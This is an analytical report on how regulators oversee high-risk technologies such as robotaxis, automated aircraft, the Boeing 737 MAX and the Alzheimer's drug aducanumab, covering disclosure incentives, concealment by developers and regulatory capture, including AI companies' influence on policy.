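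Uber and the British company Wayve instead launched their London service on 3 September under ordinary private hire rules, which require a licensed driver in the seat. Kersley's *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year* (2026) reports that the service had 12 vehicles. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reports that they still carried drivers at the start of November.

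Part of the delay concerns local consent. Transport for London (TfL) has promised guidance on how it will decide whether to consent, but has given no date, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). A developer can talk to TfL early, as the government advises, but can't yet find out what TfL will require. Kersley also points to disputes inside TfL and limits of the technology, so the missing guidance probably doesn't explain all of the delay.

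### The US federal government

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate and order a recall if the vehicles don't. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, but not how well software drives. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has not needed federal approval for its current fleet because its cars have ordinary controls.

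Zoox needed approval because its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals. It had first certified the vehicle itself, and NHTSA opened an investigation in 2022. In 2025 the agency closed the investigation by granting an exemption for demonstrations, on condition that Zoox remove or cover any claim that its vehicles met all federal standards, Just Auto reported. The company could then offer free rides. Such permissions can be narrow. The conditions in one NHTSA letter cover only the vehicles on an attached list and prohibit paid rides.

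Zoox needed a second exemption to run a commercial service. In a March 2026 Federal Register notice, NHTSA asked for public comments on the application and suggestions for conditions. It granted the exemption from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028, covering parts of eight standards and up to 2,500 vehicles a year (NHTSA, 2026). Zoox still needs state and local approval before it can charge passengers, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026).

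The exemption gives NHTSA more influence over Zoox's driving software than it has over Waymo's. The agency attached operating conditions that it can update as the technology and the service change, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*. This is odd, since a missing steering wheel is weak evidence of how well a car drives. The added influence also gives developers a reason not to request an exemption. Tesla certified up to 1,000 of its Cybercabs itself, and NHTSA is now investigating (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*).

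NHTSA is developing safety requirements for automated vehicles. For now it relies mainly on guidance, recalls and a 2021 order that makes companies report crashes, so the agency usually learns about a driving fault after it has occurred on the road.

### California

California fills some of this gap. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, a second for testing without one, and a third for public use. The California Public Utilities Commission decides separately whether a company may carry passengers and charge them.

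Before the first stage, the developer certifies that it has tested the vehicle under controlled conditions. During testing, it must report collisions within ten days, and each year it reports how often the software disengaged or the safety driver took over. To reach the third stage, it describes the roads, speeds and weather the vehicle can handle and summarises its tests in those conditions. The DMV can restrict or suspend a permit, but it does not examine the software in detail and relies largely on what the developer certifies and reports. This reliance became a serious weakness in the case of Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors controlled.

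### The Cruise crash

Cruise had gone through California's stages in order. In 2021 the DMV let it deploy driverless cars in parts of San Francisco between 10 pm and 6 am, at no more than 30 miles per hour. Cruise began charging for rides in 2022. In August 2023 the utilities commission allowed it to charge for rides throughout the city at any hour, over the objections of city officials. About a week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet.

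On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and began to pull the car over out of the traffic, its response to a minor collision. The woman was trapped underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour, before it stopped again. She survived with severe injuries, and the human driver fled.

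By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Staff met officials from the city, NHTSA and the DMV that day and planned to rely on a video to show what had happened. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly, and that Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging aloud. The DMV said the video it saw ended at the first stop, while Cruise maintained that it had played the full video. The company also gave journalists a shorter clip and left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

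The DMV heard about the second movement from another agency, asked for the footage and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits, mainly on the grounds that the cars were unsafe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after a similar crash. Its chief executive resigned in November.

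The penalties came later and were small, totaling about $2.1 million. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the utilities commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine in a deal that let it avoid prosecution if it kept to the terms. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition. By then, losing the permits had set Cruise back more than a year in its home market, which probably mattered far more than the fines.

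Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that the employees had set out to deceive officials in the meetings. The DMV still went ten days without knowing the most important fact about the crash, after years of regular contact with the company.

An early design review could have helped here. Even without foreseeing this particular accident, reviewers could have asked what the car would do after a collision if it could not locate the person. Boeing's reviewers missed a similar question about the 787 battery when they accepted that a failure would stay within one cell.

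### A pilotless Cessna

Aviation regulators have so far kept most machine-learning software from controlling aircraft. Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, wants to automate the Cessna Caravan, a small cargo plane that already has a type certificate. It has asked the FAA to approve its navigation and autopilot system as a modification to the plane. The system follows rules that engineers wrote and does not depend on machine learning to fly, so reviewers can trace what it should do in each situation.

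This choice simplified the regulatory path. In June 2023 the company announced that the FAA had accepted its certification plan, which relied on existing rules without special conditions or exemptions. Joby, by contrast, needed a set of new criteria for its air taxi. In November 2023, in a demonstration that did not certify the system, a Caravan flew for about 12 minutes from Hollister, California, with nobody on board, while a remote pilot supervised from a control centre about 50 miles away.

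Reliable Robotics also plans to work in stages, first certifying its system with a pilot on board who can take over, and later removing the pilot. Some questions can wait until the second stage, such as how the plane avoids other aircraft without a pilot looking out of the window, and what it does if it loses its radio link to the ground.

Flying conditions are easier to describe in advance than street conditions because planes follow published procedures, controllers keep many of them apart, and runways are free of street traffic such as cyclists. Wisk, Boeing's air taxi subsidiary, has also chosen rule-based software for its pilotless aircraft. Both companies have given up some flexibility for a system the FAA already knows how to assess.

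### Rules for machine learning in aircraft

The usual way to check aircraft software is to write down each requirement, trace it to the code that meets it, and test that code. The tracing step fails for a neural network that has learned to find a runway in a camera image, because no particular line of code describes a runway.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in flight. If a system has stopped learning, the FAA can examine a fixed version and require a new review when the developer retrains it. A system that keeps learning could change after every flight, so approval of one version would offer little assurance about later ones. The roadmap recommends starting with lower-risk uses and building on experience.

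The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further towards requirements, with an approach it calls learning assurance. For the runway system, the developer would first define the conditions of use, including runway types, light and weather. It would then show that its training images cover those conditions and measure how well the network performs on images kept out of training. The developer would also have to monitor whether the aircraft has left the conditions the network was trained for. A reviewer could then find gaps in the data, such as a lack of snow-covered runways, without being able to interpret the network itself.

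In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications on these lines in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, and took comments until February 2026. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It excludes software that keeps learning in service and systems with more autonomy, so even the most developed proposal does not cover a learned system that flies a plane alone. Aviation regulators are starting with less demanding tasks, whereas road regulators started by letting learned systems operate unsupervised in a few places.

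### How much can limited operation reveal?

Limited operation exposes a system to surroundings that no reviewer could have listed, while putting relatively few people at risk. Cruise's fault came to light when the company had hundreds of cars rather than tens of thousands, and the DMV could take them off the road in a day. Regulators have no comparable remedy for a reactor whose containment has the wrong shape. The harm from a faulty car is also limited to the people near it.

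Small early trials can reveal common faults, but regulators can get strong evidence about deaths only once the fleet is large. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of American drivers. If each car drives 50,000 miles a year, Wayve and Uber's 12 cars would need about 460 years. A fleet of 2,500 would need a little over two years, roughly the length of Zoox's exemption.

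Less severe crashes are more common, so their rates can be compared after fewer miles. The British consultation cites Waymo's own research, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. This is substantial evidence of the system's safety in the places where it drove. The London committee doubts that the result will carry over to London's streets, and the consultation warns that it may not apply to other companies. It also may not hold after a major software update, because the old version's miles are evidence about the new version only to the extent that the two behave alike.

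Granting permission in stages can catch many of the problems that design review cannot foresee, provided that the stages are long enough to reveal the important failures and that the regulator hears about them. Section 24 of Britain's Act addresses reporting by making it a crime for a company to give the minister false or misleading safety information, even while it is still seeking authorisation. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* notes that the offences also cover withholding relevant information. Section 25 creates a more serious offence for cases involving death or serious injury. Both sections are due to take effect in late 2027, so the first driverless pilots may begin without them.

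## Can a regulator judge what only the developer knows?

A developer almost always knows more about its system than the regulator who must judge it. Economists call this information asymmetry. For example, when Cruise's staff met officials the day after the San Francisco crash, only the company knew that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

Concealment is only one reason a regulator may misjudge a design. Boeing's tests had not shown how easily a failure could spread through the 787's battery, so Boeing could not have told the FAA. A regulator can also know a fact and miss its significance, as the FAA did with the two battery accidents during the 787's development.

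Questions and penalties may get a developer to disclose a fact it is hiding, but finding a fact that nobody has looked for takes a test. If the regulator's staff cannot interpret the documents they already have, sending them more may make things worse.

### Why silence should count against a developer

In economic theory, a seller that cannot lie should reveal what only it knows. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and may not lie, but can say as little as it likes. If the label reads "at least six", a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer should assume that the box is empty. A seller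 with any apples therefore does best to state the exact number. Economists call this unravelling, because each seller that discloses makes the remaining silent ones look worse.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) applied the same reasoning to what he called persuasion games, such as one between a regulated firm and its regulator. In his model, the decision-maker assumes that anything the firm withholds is very unfavourable, so the firm does best to disclose everything. By this reasoning, if a company reports how its reactor's bearings perform only in mild and moderate earthquakes, the regulator should assume that they fail in severe ones.

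### When silence proves little

The argument depends on strong assumptions. Grossman assumes that buyers can check every statement afterwards at no cost, and that they know the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom assumes that the decision-maker can tell when the firm is withholding something.

In practice, a developer may be silent because it has not tested its design. Suppose 100 developers each have a design with a 50% chance of being flawed, and 60 of them have run a test that shows whether it is. The 30 with good results publish them. The 30 with bad results say nothing, and neither do the 40 that never tested, 20 of which have flawed designs. The regulator faces 70 silent developers, 50 of them with flawed designs, so it should put the chance of a flaw in any one of their designs at 71%. A developer that failed the test is therefore much better off staying silent than disclosing the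 result, which would show the regulator that its design is flawed.

Forcing developers to publish every result would expose the 30 failures, but it would also weaken the incentive to test. If a developer reported nothing, the regulator would infer only that it had not tested, and would put the chance of a flaw at 50%. Testing would be as likely to harm the developer's case as to help it. A duty to disclose therefore works better alongside a duty to test.

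The regulator's limited attention is another difficulty. Milgrom shows that if the decision-maker can absorb only so many facts, the firm can report the most favourable ones and leave out the rest. This is a reason for the regulator to choose what it examines. ONR does so in Generic Design Assessment, but in the preliminary design review the developer picks the topics.

A regulator may also be unaware that there is anything to ask about. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a company selling to consumers, some of whom do not know that the product might have a harmful effect. The more such consumers there are, the less likely the company is to disclose. An official who has never heard of a feature is in a similar position to these consumers, and will not notice that a document leaves it out.

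### Learning from what a developer is willing to pay for

A regulator can also draw conclusions from a developer's decision to apply. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models a firm that knows more than the regulator about how good its product is. The firm can pay for tests whose results both sides see, pay to submit the product for approval, or give up. The regulator has a higher standard than the firm and can only approve or refuse.

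Because applying costs money, a firm that applies probably thinks well of its product, and firms with the worst products stay away. But firms whose products fall just short of the standard still find it worth applying. The regulator cannot reliably tell these products from slightly better ones, so it wrongly approves some and wrongly refuses others. Raising the cost of applying does not solve this. In Carpenter and Ting's model, it leads the regulator to trust applicants more and so approve more bad products. Carpenter and Ting found support in FDA drug decisions for some of the model's predictions about mistaken approvals, but did not test its predictions about mistaken refusals.

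*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) is about facts that neither the firm nor the regulator knows yet. The firm pays for research, both sides see the results, and the regulator decides when there is enough evidence. Since more research costs the regulator nothing directly, it is tempted to keep asking for more. A firm that expects this gives up sooner when early results are poor, and the regulator loses evidence it would have wanted. If the regulator instead commits to a fixed standard at the start, its best choice is somewhat more lenient than the standard it would otherwise apply. The firm then does more research, and both sides are better off.

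Regulators can make that commitment during early engagement. The FDA comes close to this when it agrees to stand by its advice on a test plan. However, the model leaves out private information, so it offers no protection against a firm that hides results. A fixed standard can also omit the failure that matters most, as the 787's battery tests did.

### When does it pay to admit a flaw?

A simple calculation shows why timing matters. The figures are illustrative. A developer finds a flaw and knows that if it tells the regulator, it will have to fix it. If it cares only about money, it will reveal the flaw when

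cost of the fix < chance of discovery × loss if discovered.

Suppose a hidden flaw has a 30% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the developer £200 million. The expected loss from hiding it is £60 million, so the developer reveals the flaw only if fixing it costs less than that. It would reveal the flaw while the design is still on paper, when the fix costs £10 million, but stay silent after construction, when the same fix costs £100 million.

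Early contact helps because the regulator can ask while an honest answer would cost the developer little. To get an honest answer after construction, the regulator would have to raise the chance of discovery above 50%, or the loss above about £333 million. The developer's threshold also excludes harm to anyone else, so it would still be £60 million even if an accident would cost the public £1 billion.

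Early contact backfires if the regulator later uses the developer's candour against it. Suppose the developer admits the flaw that would cost £10 million to fix, and the regulator then treats the whole design with suspicion, causing a delay that costs £55 million. Disclosing the flaw now costs £65 million in total, which is over the threshold, so the developer hides a flaw it could have fixed cheaply. It may also avoid tests whose results it would have to share.

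The regulator could promise not to penalise a developer for an early statement that turns out to be wrong, provided the developer corrects it promptly. It cannot promise to ignore what it hears, because an early admission may reveal a serious danger.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing talked to the FAA throughout the development of the 737 MAX. Two of the airliners later crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. The two main sources on what went wrong are the facts Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with the Department of Justice and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing,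 FAA Missteps, House Says*, but much of it relies on documents from Boeing and the FAA.

Boeing began developing the MAX in 2011 to compete with a new, more fuel-efficient Airbus. It fitted larger engines to the existing 737, and as a result the nose tended to pitch up in a sharp turn at high speed, a test manoeuvre outside normal airline flying. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

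Two separate groups at the FAA had to approve the 737 MAX. One judged whether it was airworthy. The other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training pilots of the previous 737 would need. Boeing wanted no more than "Level B", a course that pilots could complete on a tablet in a few hours. A higher level could have required time in a simulator, which would have made the MAX less attractive to airlines.

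This goal shaped what Boeing said about MCAS from early on. In June 2013, employees planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring a "greater certification and training impact". Two years later, Boeing told the training group that MCAS could activate only in the high-speed turn, which was true at the time.

In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign of the MCAS software that gave it more power at low speed, to help the aircraft meet requirements on how it behaves near a stall. MCAS had originally worked between about 0.6 and 0.8 times the speed of sound. It could now work from about 0.2, which includes speeds around take-off and landing. Within hours of the approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. House Committee on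 Transportation and Infrastructure staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

Boeing told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the wider speed range but did not tell the training group, which provisionally chose Level B in August 2016. Boeing's chief technical pilot, who led the company's dealings with that group, seems not to have known either. He found out in a simulator that November and wrote to a colleague, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that nobody had told the two of them.

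Until then, this was a failure of communication, both within Boeing and between Boeing and the FAA. According to the facts Boeing admitted, it then became fraud. The two pilots knew the training group had relied on outdated information but did not correct it. Within days, the chief technical pilot asked the group to delete MCAS from its draft report, saying the system operated outside normal flight, and he repeated the request in January 2017. The final report, published that July, required only Level B training and did not mention MCAS.

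On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied only on that sensor, although the aircraft had two, and pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea. The training group learned about the wider speed range only after this crash. A false sensor reading set off MCAS again on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, and the FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

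### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

As with the 787, the FAA had delegated part of its certification work to Boeing employees, known as authorised representatives. Some of them knew of problems that the FAA needed to hear about. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will react within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, but House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

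In 2015, a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and about whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Both problems contributed to the crashes, but the FAA did not hear about the 2016 concerns.

Not every such silence broke the rules; Boeing, for example, had no legal duty to share the ten-second test. The representatives' position also made it harder for them to speak up. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

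Hidden facts were therefore only part of the problem with the MAX. The airworthiness staff had been told about the wider speed range, yet neither they nor Boeing treated MCAS as critical to safety. The House staff concluded that the FAA had asked too few questions and that its offices had communicated poorly with each other.

### What the criminal case established

In January 2021 Boeing accepted a charge of conspiring to defraud the training group, under an agreement that postponed prosecution. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion: $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and $243.6 million as a criminal penalty (AIN, *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds*, 2021).

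The charge covered only what two employees told one part of the FAA about training, not the decision to rely on a single sensor. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022, so the account of his intentions rests on Boeing's admission, not a conviction. The victims' families thought the agreed facts left out too much, and their *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts* (2024) called the original statement a "limited recitation" and added to it.

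In May 2024, the government told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud (Department of Justice, *United States v. Boeing Company*). Boeing agreed to plead guilty that year, but in May 2025 the department agreed to dismiss the charge, and Boeing agreed to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion, including another $445 million for the families (PBS, *DOJ reaches deal to allow Boeing to avoid prosecution over 737 Max*). Two senators had urged the department not to let Boeing avoid prosecution (OPB, 2025).

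The case shows a weakness in the advice to distrust silence. The training group had received a clear and accurate description of MCAS early on, in 2015, so it wrongly believed it knew the system and had no obvious reason to find Boeing's later silence suspicious.

Early contact also did little to reduce what Boeing stood to lose by being honest. In the illustrative calculation, a developer loses little by admitting a problem early because a drawing is easy to change. But Boeing feared the cost of training, which would have been much the same whenever the FAA learned the facts. Once the group had provisionally chosen Level B, Boeing also risked losing that decision if it corrected the record.

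### Remedies

**Burden of proof.** Licensing regimes already require the developer to show that its system is safe, so missing information counts against the developer. The NRC could therefore refuse Oklo's application without proving that the reactor was dangerous. But the burden helps only with questions the regulator thinks to ask, and it must cover changes as well as the original design. The FAA training group's provisional decision assumed no significant changes to the aircraft, but the group relied on Boeing to report any. If the group had required a signed list of flight-control changes before its final report, the list would probably have included the wider speed range, since Boeing had already reported that change to another part of the FAA. A single record of changes that both FAA groups could see might have worked just as well.

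**Independent analysis** is the most direct way to find facts that the developer has not looked for. The NTSB's nail tests found such facts about the 787's battery, though only after it had failed in service. An FAA pilot who faced an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator might have discovered what Boeing's pilot discovered in 2012. Independent analysis need not strain the regulator's budget, since ONR, for example, charges developers for the research it commissions. But the regulator still needs specialists who can choose the right test and interpret the result, and it does not gain them by delegating the work to the developer's employees.

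**Penalties for false statements** raise the developer's loss if someone discovers a flaw. They work less well when the company and its staff face different risks. In 2014 Boeing's chief technical pilot wrote that if the company lost Level B, he would get the blame for costing it "tens of millions of dollars". Suppose the figure was $50 million. Honesty would still have been worthwhile for Boeing if the chance of a $2.5 billion loss was above 2%. An employee who expected blame for the $50 million, and would never have to pay the $2.5 billion, could easily decide that it wasn't. Penalties should therefore reach the managers who set goals such as keeping Level B. They should also be heavier for failing to correct a statement than for making an early mistake, or developers may say less in early talks.

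**Protected reporting by staff** raises the chance of discovery. In the illustrative calculation, raising it from 30% to 55% lifts the threshold to £110 million, so the developer would reveal even the £100 million flaw. The representatives who worried about MCAS in 2015 and 2016 had the kind of information that staff should be able to report this way. Such reporting cannot reveal problems that no employee has noticed, and it depends on employees believing that the regulator will act on their reports. In a draft internal survey from 2020, 49% of the FAA staff who responded believed that safety concerns would not be addressed.

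## Does working closely with developers capture the regulator?

A regulator that knows too little usually asks the developer for more information, which leads to more meetings and a longer relationship. Officials may then start to treat the developer's success as their own. This risks regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions favour the interests of those it regulates over the public's.

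### Three tests for capture

Critics often use "capture" for any decision that pleases an industry. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) limit the term to cases where an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly or consistently turns the rules or their application away from the public interest and towards its own.

Anyone who claims that a regulator has been captured has to show three things. The first is what the public interest required, stated in a way that evidence could contradict. The second is that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's. The third is that the industry wanted this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

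People disagree about the public interest, so the first test is hard to apply. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking at the aims that legislators wrote into law. The third test is harder still. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president, advising him not to seek the abolition of the commission that regulated railways. Olney predicted that as the commission aged it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, which scholars have quoted ever since as proof of capture, shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected.

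Their best example of capture is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the American airline market, but even in that case they find the proof of the industry's role incomplete. They accept that such a strict standard will miss some real cases, but think false accusations are currently the more common mistake.

Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rules, or with completely new rules and a new agency. Evidence of some capture is therefore not enough to justify ending a regulator's contact with developers.

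### How contact can turn into influence

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. He was thinking of material interest, such as campaign contributions to politicians who then keep new competitors out of a market. More recent worries are mostly about industries getting rules weakened or left unenforced, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture.

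Early engagement gives the regulator a fairly small additional material interest. British reactor developers must pay the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) its fees whatever it concludes, so ONR has no financial reason to reach a favourable conclusion, though it may have a financial reason to keep the developer in the process.

Dependence on the industry's information is a bigger concern, because early on the developer may be the only source of facts about a design. If the developer also chooses the topics, as in the British preliminary design review, it influences which questions officials consider. The FAA's pilot-training group depended on Boeing in this way during the development of the 737 MAX.

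Early engagement probably does most to strengthen a shared outlook between regulators and developers. Through repeated contact, officials can adopt an industry's assumptions and vocabulary without noticing, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. Months of solving problems together give this many chances to happen, and it may happen without anyone at the company planning it. Unplanned influence would fail Carpenter and Moss's test of intent, but it could serve the public just as badly.

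Finally, staff move between regulators and companies. An official who hopes for a job with a developer may be lenient with it, and one who came from a developer may still think like its employees. Early engagement introduces officials to possible employers and gives them rare experience with a new technology.

### Why approvals prove little

ONR has approved every reactor design that completed a full GDA. This could be a sign of capture, although two developers withdrew along the way and the EPR's designers added the hardwired backup that ONR wanted. Good early advice should raise the approval rate, since weak applicants drop out and others fix their designs, but capture would raise it too.

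Stigler thought researchers could infer a regulation's true purpose from who gained and who lost. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's objection that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. They also cite Carpenter's 2004 article *Protection without Capture*, which shows mathematically that Stigler's inference is invalid. In the article's model, a regulator that learns about a product before deciding whether to approve it can favour familiar firms without being captured by them.

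A simple example with invented figures shows how. Suppose a regulator approves a product once it is 95% sure that the product is safe. Safe products always pass its test, and unsafe ones pass a third of the time. The regulator knows nothing about a newcomer, so it starts out 50% sure that the newcomer's product is safe. One pass raises its confidence to 75%, a second to 90% and a third to 96%. For a firm whose past products were safe nine times out of ten, the regulator starts at 90%, and one pass raises its confidence to 96%. The familiar firm therefore needs one pass and the newcomer needs three, although the regulator holds both to the same standard.

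The example also suggests how to tell the two explanations apart. If the regulator's trust is justified, about 4% of approved products should turn out to be unsafe, whichever kind of firm made them. If the share is higher for the familiar firm, the regulator has trusted it too much. Capture is one possible reason, but a past record may also be a poor guide to a new product. For example, Boeing relied on the good record of industrial batteries when it estimated how often the 787's batteries would fail.

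Developers have an incentive to earn this trust. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) note in *An FDA for AI?* that drug companies make much of their profit from their newest products, so even a successful company needs more approvals. If the regulator thinks well of the company, those approvals are more likely and come faster. This rewards honest testing, but it also rewards companies that merely seem cooperative, and early meetings give them many chances to make that impression.

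### Aducanumab

In 2019 no approved drug changed the course of Alzheimer's disease, which affects more than six million Americans. The drug company Biogen was testing aducanumab, an antibody that clears deposits of a protein called amyloid from the brain. That March, Biogen stopped two large trials after an independent committee's analysis indicated they were unlikely to succeed.

Two months later, Biogen's head of research discussed the findings with Billy Dunn, the director of the FDA's Office of Neuroscience, at a conference in Philadelphia. Dunn suggested a formal meeting, which took place in June. By then, one trial seemed to show a benefit and the other did not. The FDA described the data in its records as "incomplete, complicated, and partially discordant". Biogen and the FDA agreed to analyse the data together in a working group.

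The fullest account of what followed is *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report on the drug, under its trade name, from the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce. Committee staff investigated for 18 months and reviewed more than 500,000 pages of documents. They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between July 2019 and July 2020, more than two a week. Their breakdown lists 52 working-group meetings, 45 of them with Dunn present, and 66 other calls and exchanges, a total of 118.

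Nobody knows the total number of contacts because the FDA did not keep complete records. An FDA reviewer said Biogen kept the notes of the working-group meetings and emailed them to the agency. FDA staff did not file all of these notes, though the agency's procedures required it, and there was no official record of the 66 other contacts.

Biogen completed its application in July 2020, and that November the FDA put the evidence to a committee of outside experts. The FDA and a company normally write separate briefing documents for such a committee, so that the advisers can compare their views. This time they wrote one together, which the FDA had done only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. The FDA showed Biogen drafts of its own responses, and in October it asked the company to move into Biogen's section a paragraph that FDA staff had written. The FDA's statisticians, who doubted the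 evidence, first saw the document two or three days before their comments were due.

None of the 11 advisers recommended approval. In April 2021 a council of senior FDA experts also responded unfavourably to the case for ordinary approval, which the agency had been considering for nine months. Three weeks later, the FDA told Biogen that it would instead consider accelerated approval, which lets a company rely on an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, as long as the company confirms the benefit later. The FDA chose the reduction in amyloid as the measure and approved the drug on 7 June 2021, without asking the outside advisers about accelerated approval. The approval letter went out under Dunn's name.

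Three of the advisers resigned in protest. The FDA had approved the drug for anyone with Alzheimer's, although Biogen had tested it only on people in the early stages. A month later the agency narrowed the approval to match the trials. Biogen first priced the drug at $56,000 a year, but earned only $3 million from it in 2021. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance scheme that covers most Alzheimer's patients, restricted coverage to people in approved studies. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling the drug, and said safety and effectiveness were not the reason.

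The FDA began an internal review after the consumer group Public Citizen complained about the collaboration. The review finished a week before the approval and found no evidence that contacts before the application were "anything but appropriate in this situation". It found the close work consistent with FDA policy, given how badly patients needed a treatment. But it also found that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects", and that a joint briefing document was inappropriate while FDA offices disagreed so strongly. When the House report came out, the agency said that its officials had acted appropriately and that it had already started carrying out the report's recommendations, according to Roll Call's *House report questions FDA's approval of Alzheimer's drug* (2022).

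The case only partly meets Carpenter and Moss's tests for capture. On the public interest, the law allowed approval if clearing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients, and the evidence for this was mixed. In September 2022, Biogen and its partner Eisai announced that another amyloid-clearing antibody, lecanemab, had slowed decline in a trial of 1,795 people. Two months later, a similar drug from Roche failed in two trials.

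The shift towards Biogen's interests is clearer. The FDA changed the drug's route to approval after its own experts objected, and it departed from its usual procedures. Biogen had a strong motive, because it thought the drug might earn as much as $18 billion a year. It also planned a "high-touch engagement strategy with regulators".

However, the FDA was also eager to work closely with the company. Dunn thought that one of the trials might be "a home run", and the agency agreed to the working group before anyone had done the analysis needed to check this. A shared outlook explains this eagerness at least as well as pressure from Biogen. The case is strong evidence that close contact can weaken a regulator's independent judgement, but a single decision with mixed causes does not establish capture in the strict sense.

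### How AI companies influence policy

Most research on capture in AI is about how rules are written, because governments have made few decisions about individual models. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups in 17 sessions in early 2024. They excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

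| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, such as presenting regulation as a threat to the race with China | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academic research, often through funding | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The social and intellectual status of people in the industry | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

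Most of the experts worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. The experts disagreed about how much the movement of staff between government and industry had mattered so far. One compared AI to nuclear power in the 1950s, when few credible experts had no ties to the industry. Two mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the European Union's AI Act that would have helped the company.

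Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy had already been captured. They also named 14 different goals for regulation, which shows how hard it would be to agree on what the public interest requires. The study records the opinions of a small, non-random sample of experts, and the table of channels may have influenced their answers. It does not measure whether any channel changed a policy.

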